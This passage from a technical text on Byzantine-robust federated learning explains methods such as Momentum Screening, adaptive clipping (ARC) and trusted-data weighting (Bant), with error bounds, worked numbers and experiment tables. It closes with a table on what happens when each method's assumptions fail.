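‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ G_max for every honest worker i and every x.

If G_max = 1, the unusual worker can be only about 1 away from the others. It then moves the honest average by about 0.01, and the lower bound falls to 0.000026. In general, both worlds still exist, but their minima are closer together when few workers are Byzantine.

Murata, Niwa and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Minimax Optimal Byzantine Robust Algorithm for Nonconvex Objectives*, prove that the floor is of order δ²G_max² under this assumption, and that no algorithm can achieve a better order. In their method, Momentum Screening, honest workers send momentums, and the server averages only the vectors that have at least half of all vectors within a distance τ of them.

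If τ is at least the largest distance between two honest momentums, every honest worker passes. Since Byzantine workers are a minority, a Byzantine vector can pass only if it lies within τ of at least one honest vector, so it is at most 2τ from the honest average. Byzantine workers make up at most a share δ of all workers, so they move the average by at most 2δτ, and the squared error is at most 4δ²τ². Worker momentum gradually removes the minibatch noise, after which τ only has to cover the differences between workers' data.

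Ignoring constants, δ²G_max² is smaller than the usual floor δG² when δ < (G/G_max)². Murata and colleagues measured G_max/G at roughly 1 to 3 for several neural networks. At a ratio of 3, the new bound is better only if fewer than about 11 per cent of workers are Byzantine. The ratio is larger when a single honest worker's gradient differs from the rest. If 19 of 20 honest workers have the same gradient and the last one differs, the ratio is about 4.4, and the limit falls to about 5 per cent.

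In the experiments, 3 of 20 workers were Byzantine. Each honest worker received half of its data at random and the other half sorted by class. The table shows the lowest percentage accuracy across five attacks, using the best model from each run. Krum and the geometric median used bucketing.

| Rule | Small network, MNIST | VGG11, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 92.8 | 40.6 |
| Geometric median | 90.2 | 20.3 |
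| Centred clipping | 93.2 | 22.7 |
| Momentum Screening | 94.5 | 82.8 |

VGG11 is a much larger network than the one used on MNIST. The comparison favours Momentum Screening because the data split contained no unusually different worker, and because Murata and colleagues chose the final τ separately for each model and dataset, while centred clipping used a fixed formula for its radius. Even so, the gap on CIFAR-10 is large. Momentum Screening also doesn't need δ as an input, and the same τ worked for Byzantine shares from 5 to 45 per cent.

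### A good starting point

The breakdown point for positive B depends on letting z grow without limit. In the hospital example, the two workers that send x − z have gradients of length z at x = 0. If training starts there with no honest gradient longer than 8, z can't exceed 8, and neither can the distance between the two minima. An algorithm can then have a smaller error than the general lower bound without contradicting it, because the assumption excludes the problems that the bound relies on.

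*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to analyse a clipping method called ARC. The server sorts the received vectors by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next longest, where k is 2f(n − f)/n, rounded down. It then combines the results with an ordinary robust rule. For example, if n = 10 and f = 2, then k = 3. If the vectors have lengths 1,000, 900, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the server shortens the first three to length 5.

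Since k is at least f, the k + 1 longest vectors include at least one honest one, so after clipping no vector is longer than the longest honest gradient. A fixed cut-off would be less safe because it can cause error even when the honest workers agree exactly. If they all send 10 and the cut-off is 2, the server gets 2, whereas ARC returns 10. ARC raises a rule's κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f), so κ at most triples.

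Small starting gradients help because ARC limits how fast the model can move away from the start, and smoothness prevents the honest gradients from growing much over a short distance. In the theorem, the step size shrinks as the number of rounds grows, which also limits the total distance. Allouah and colleagues prove that the error can then fall below the general lower bound when f/n is just below 1/(2 + B²). A fuller version of the theorem raises the breakdown point to one half.

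These results are weaker than they sound. For B² = 2, they improve the error only for values of f in a range no wider than n/5,760, which will rarely contain a whole number when there are a few dozen workers. The error bound is also very large. If every honest gradient at the start has length at most ζ, the untrained model's squared gradient is at most ζ². With the theorem's constants, the bound for the trained model is more than 150·ζ², so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement over leaving the model untrained. The theorem shows that the lower bound depends on arbitrarily large starting gradients, but it doesn't show that ARC trains a good model.

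The experiments are much more encouraging. Ten honest workers with extremely uneven MNIST data trained alongside one Byzantine worker, and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean or the geometric median. The lowest accuracy across five attacks was about 15 per cent without clipping and above 85 per cent with ARC. With less uneven data and seven Byzantine workers, ARC raised the lowest accuracy from below 40 to above 80 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with very uneven data and one Byzantine worker out of 17, ARC raised accuracy with the geometric median from 16 to 60 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary training without an attacker.

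Allouah and colleagues also tested the effect of the starting point by multiplying PyTorch's default starting parameters by up to 5. ARC's advantage shrank noticeably at a factor of 4 and disappeared at 5, where accuracy was about 10 per cent. This fits the theory, but ordinary training without Byzantine workers also did very poorly at a factor of 5, so the test doesn't show a weakness specific to ARC. A good starting point is easy to ensure, since the server chooses it.

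### Trusted data at the server

Testing updates on the server's own clean data, as in the open training run described at the start, can work even when most workers are Byzantine. In *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026), the server keeps a small trial dataset. For each worker, it computes how much the loss on this dataset would fall if it followed only that worker's gradient. It ignores gradients that would raise the loss and weights the others mainly by how much they would lower it. The weights also depend on earlier rounds, so an honest worker doesn't lose all its influence after one bad minibatch.

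Suppose the trial loss is ½(x − 5)², the model is at x = 0 and the step size is 0.1. A gradient of −5 would lower the trial loss from 12.5 to about 10.1, while a gradient of 5 would raise it to about 15.1. The server rejects the gradient of 5 even if nine of ten workers send it.

In the running example, trial data can distinguish the two worlds only if they resemble the records of worker 1 or 2, because they then show that z is a minimum for some honest data.

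The guarantee has a corresponding weakness. The theorem for non-convex losses covers AutoBant, a version that chooses the weights by minimising the trial loss directly. It assumes that each honest worker satisfies

‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G_max² + B²·‖∇F(x)‖² with B² < 1/12,

and that the trial data come from the distribution of one honest worker. The average squared gradient then eventually falls to at most 3G_max² plus an error of order 1/N for N trial records, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for any number of Byzantine workers, as long as one worker is honest in every round.

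However, the term 3G_max² doesn't shrink when fewer workers are Byzantine. A server that trained only on its own data would stop where the trial gradient is zero. By the same assumption, the squared gradient of F there is at most about 1.1·G_max², apart from small-sample error. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the workers' gradients lower the floor. For a small Byzantine share, ordinary robust aggregation has a better guarantee.

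In practice the workers probably help a lot, because trial sets are small. In one experiment, five hospitals trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart recordings. The server held 100 recordings from a public dataset. Four of the five hospitals were Byzantine and sent −0.5 times the honest gradient, which reverses the direction of the plain average. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms.

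| Method | No attack | Four of five reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.13 |

SimBant is a version that compares updated models' predictions instead of their losses. FLTrust is an earlier method that also uses trusted data. AutoBant has the strongest theory of the three new methods but doesn't always perform best. When 60 per cent of hospitals had wrong labels, it scored 0.28, against 0.78 for Bant.

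Molodtsov and colleagues criticise some earlier methods for requiring the server to hold a representative sample of all workers' data, which defeats the purpose of keeping records on site. Their own method avoids this requirement, but gaps in the trial data still affect it. A Byzantine worker could send updates that improve the model's performance on the trial records but worsen it for a kind of patient missing from them. An honest hospital with many such patients might also receive little weight.

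### Workers with wrong labels

Some faulty workers follow the protocol but have bad data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email. Hackers with user accounts can mark spam as legitimate, but they can't tamper with the messages the software sends to the server.

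In the original two worlds, the plain average had a better worst case than the median and the trimmed mean, but only because the Byzantine workers sent plausible gradients. If they can send only plausible gradients, the plain average no longer has its main weakness.

If a share δ of the workers is poisoned and each poisoned worker's full gradient is always within a distance A of the honest average, the poisoned workers move the plain average by at most δA. The error floor is then of order δ²A². For a robust rule, Peng and colleagues obtain a floor of order r²G_max², where r is the rule's worst error relative to the largest honest deviation. They show that r is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. The two floors omit the same constants.

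If A = G_max = 1 and 10 per cent of workers are poisoned, the plain average has a floor of 0.01, and no robust rule has a bound below about 0.016. At 40 per cent, these figures are 0.16 and 1. If honest workers have nearly identical data, G_max is close to zero and a robust rule is much better, because wrong labels still shift the plain average. Peng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order δ² times the smaller of A² and G_max², so the plain average has the best possible order when A is at most of order G_max.

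A is provably finite for linear classifiers that output class probabilities. The gradient for one image is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the pixel values, and no choice of label can make this difference large. The argument doesn't apply to least-squares regression, where a false label of one million produces a huge gradient.

The experiments used ten workers, one with wrong labels, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each worker held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate method, and A was close to G_max, as the theory requires. All methods were less accurate than training without an attack, which was unavoidable because the poisoned worker held all the images of one class. With identically distributed data, robust rules did better than the plain average for linear classifiers on MNIST, and most methods did about equally well for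 neural networks.

### Checking the assumptions

Most of these assumptions describe the honest workers, whom the server can't identify. If some gradients stay large late in training, the honest workers may not share a minimiser, or Byzantine workers may be sending large gradients on purpose. As with G and B, researchers can measure G_max only in a simulation.

In each round, the server can bound the honest gradient by averaging the gradients from every group of n − f workers. If at most f workers are Byzantine, at least one of these groups is entirely honest, so the honest average is one of the computed averages. In the running example with z = 4, the averages range from x − 1 to x, so the server knows the honest gradient to within 1 without assuming anything about G. If the range is narrow, the estimate is good whatever the Byzantine workers sent, but a single message of −1,000 makes the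 range too wide to be useful. Computing the full range may also be impractical with many workers and parameters.

Since the server often can't confirm an assumption, it matters what happens when the assumption is wrong.

| Assumption | Method | Consequence if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared minimiser | Worker momentum with a robust rule | The usual error floor returns |
| Exact redundancy | Dropping the f longest gradients | An error remains, which grows with the gap ε |
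| Small starting gradients | ARC | The usual guarantee holds with κ up to three times as large |
| Limit on every honest worker | Momentum Screening | The server may discard honest workers |
| Representative trial data | Bant | The model favours data like the server's own |
| Wrong labels only | Plain average | One worker can move the model anywhere |

A server loses nothing by assuming a shared minimiser, because it would use the same algorithm without that assumption. Relying on the plain average is much riskier. When Murata and colleagues trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with 3 of 20 workers Byzantine, plain averaging reached at least 84 per cent accuracy under four attacks, including wrong labels and mimic, but only 19 per cent under the "a little is enough" attack.
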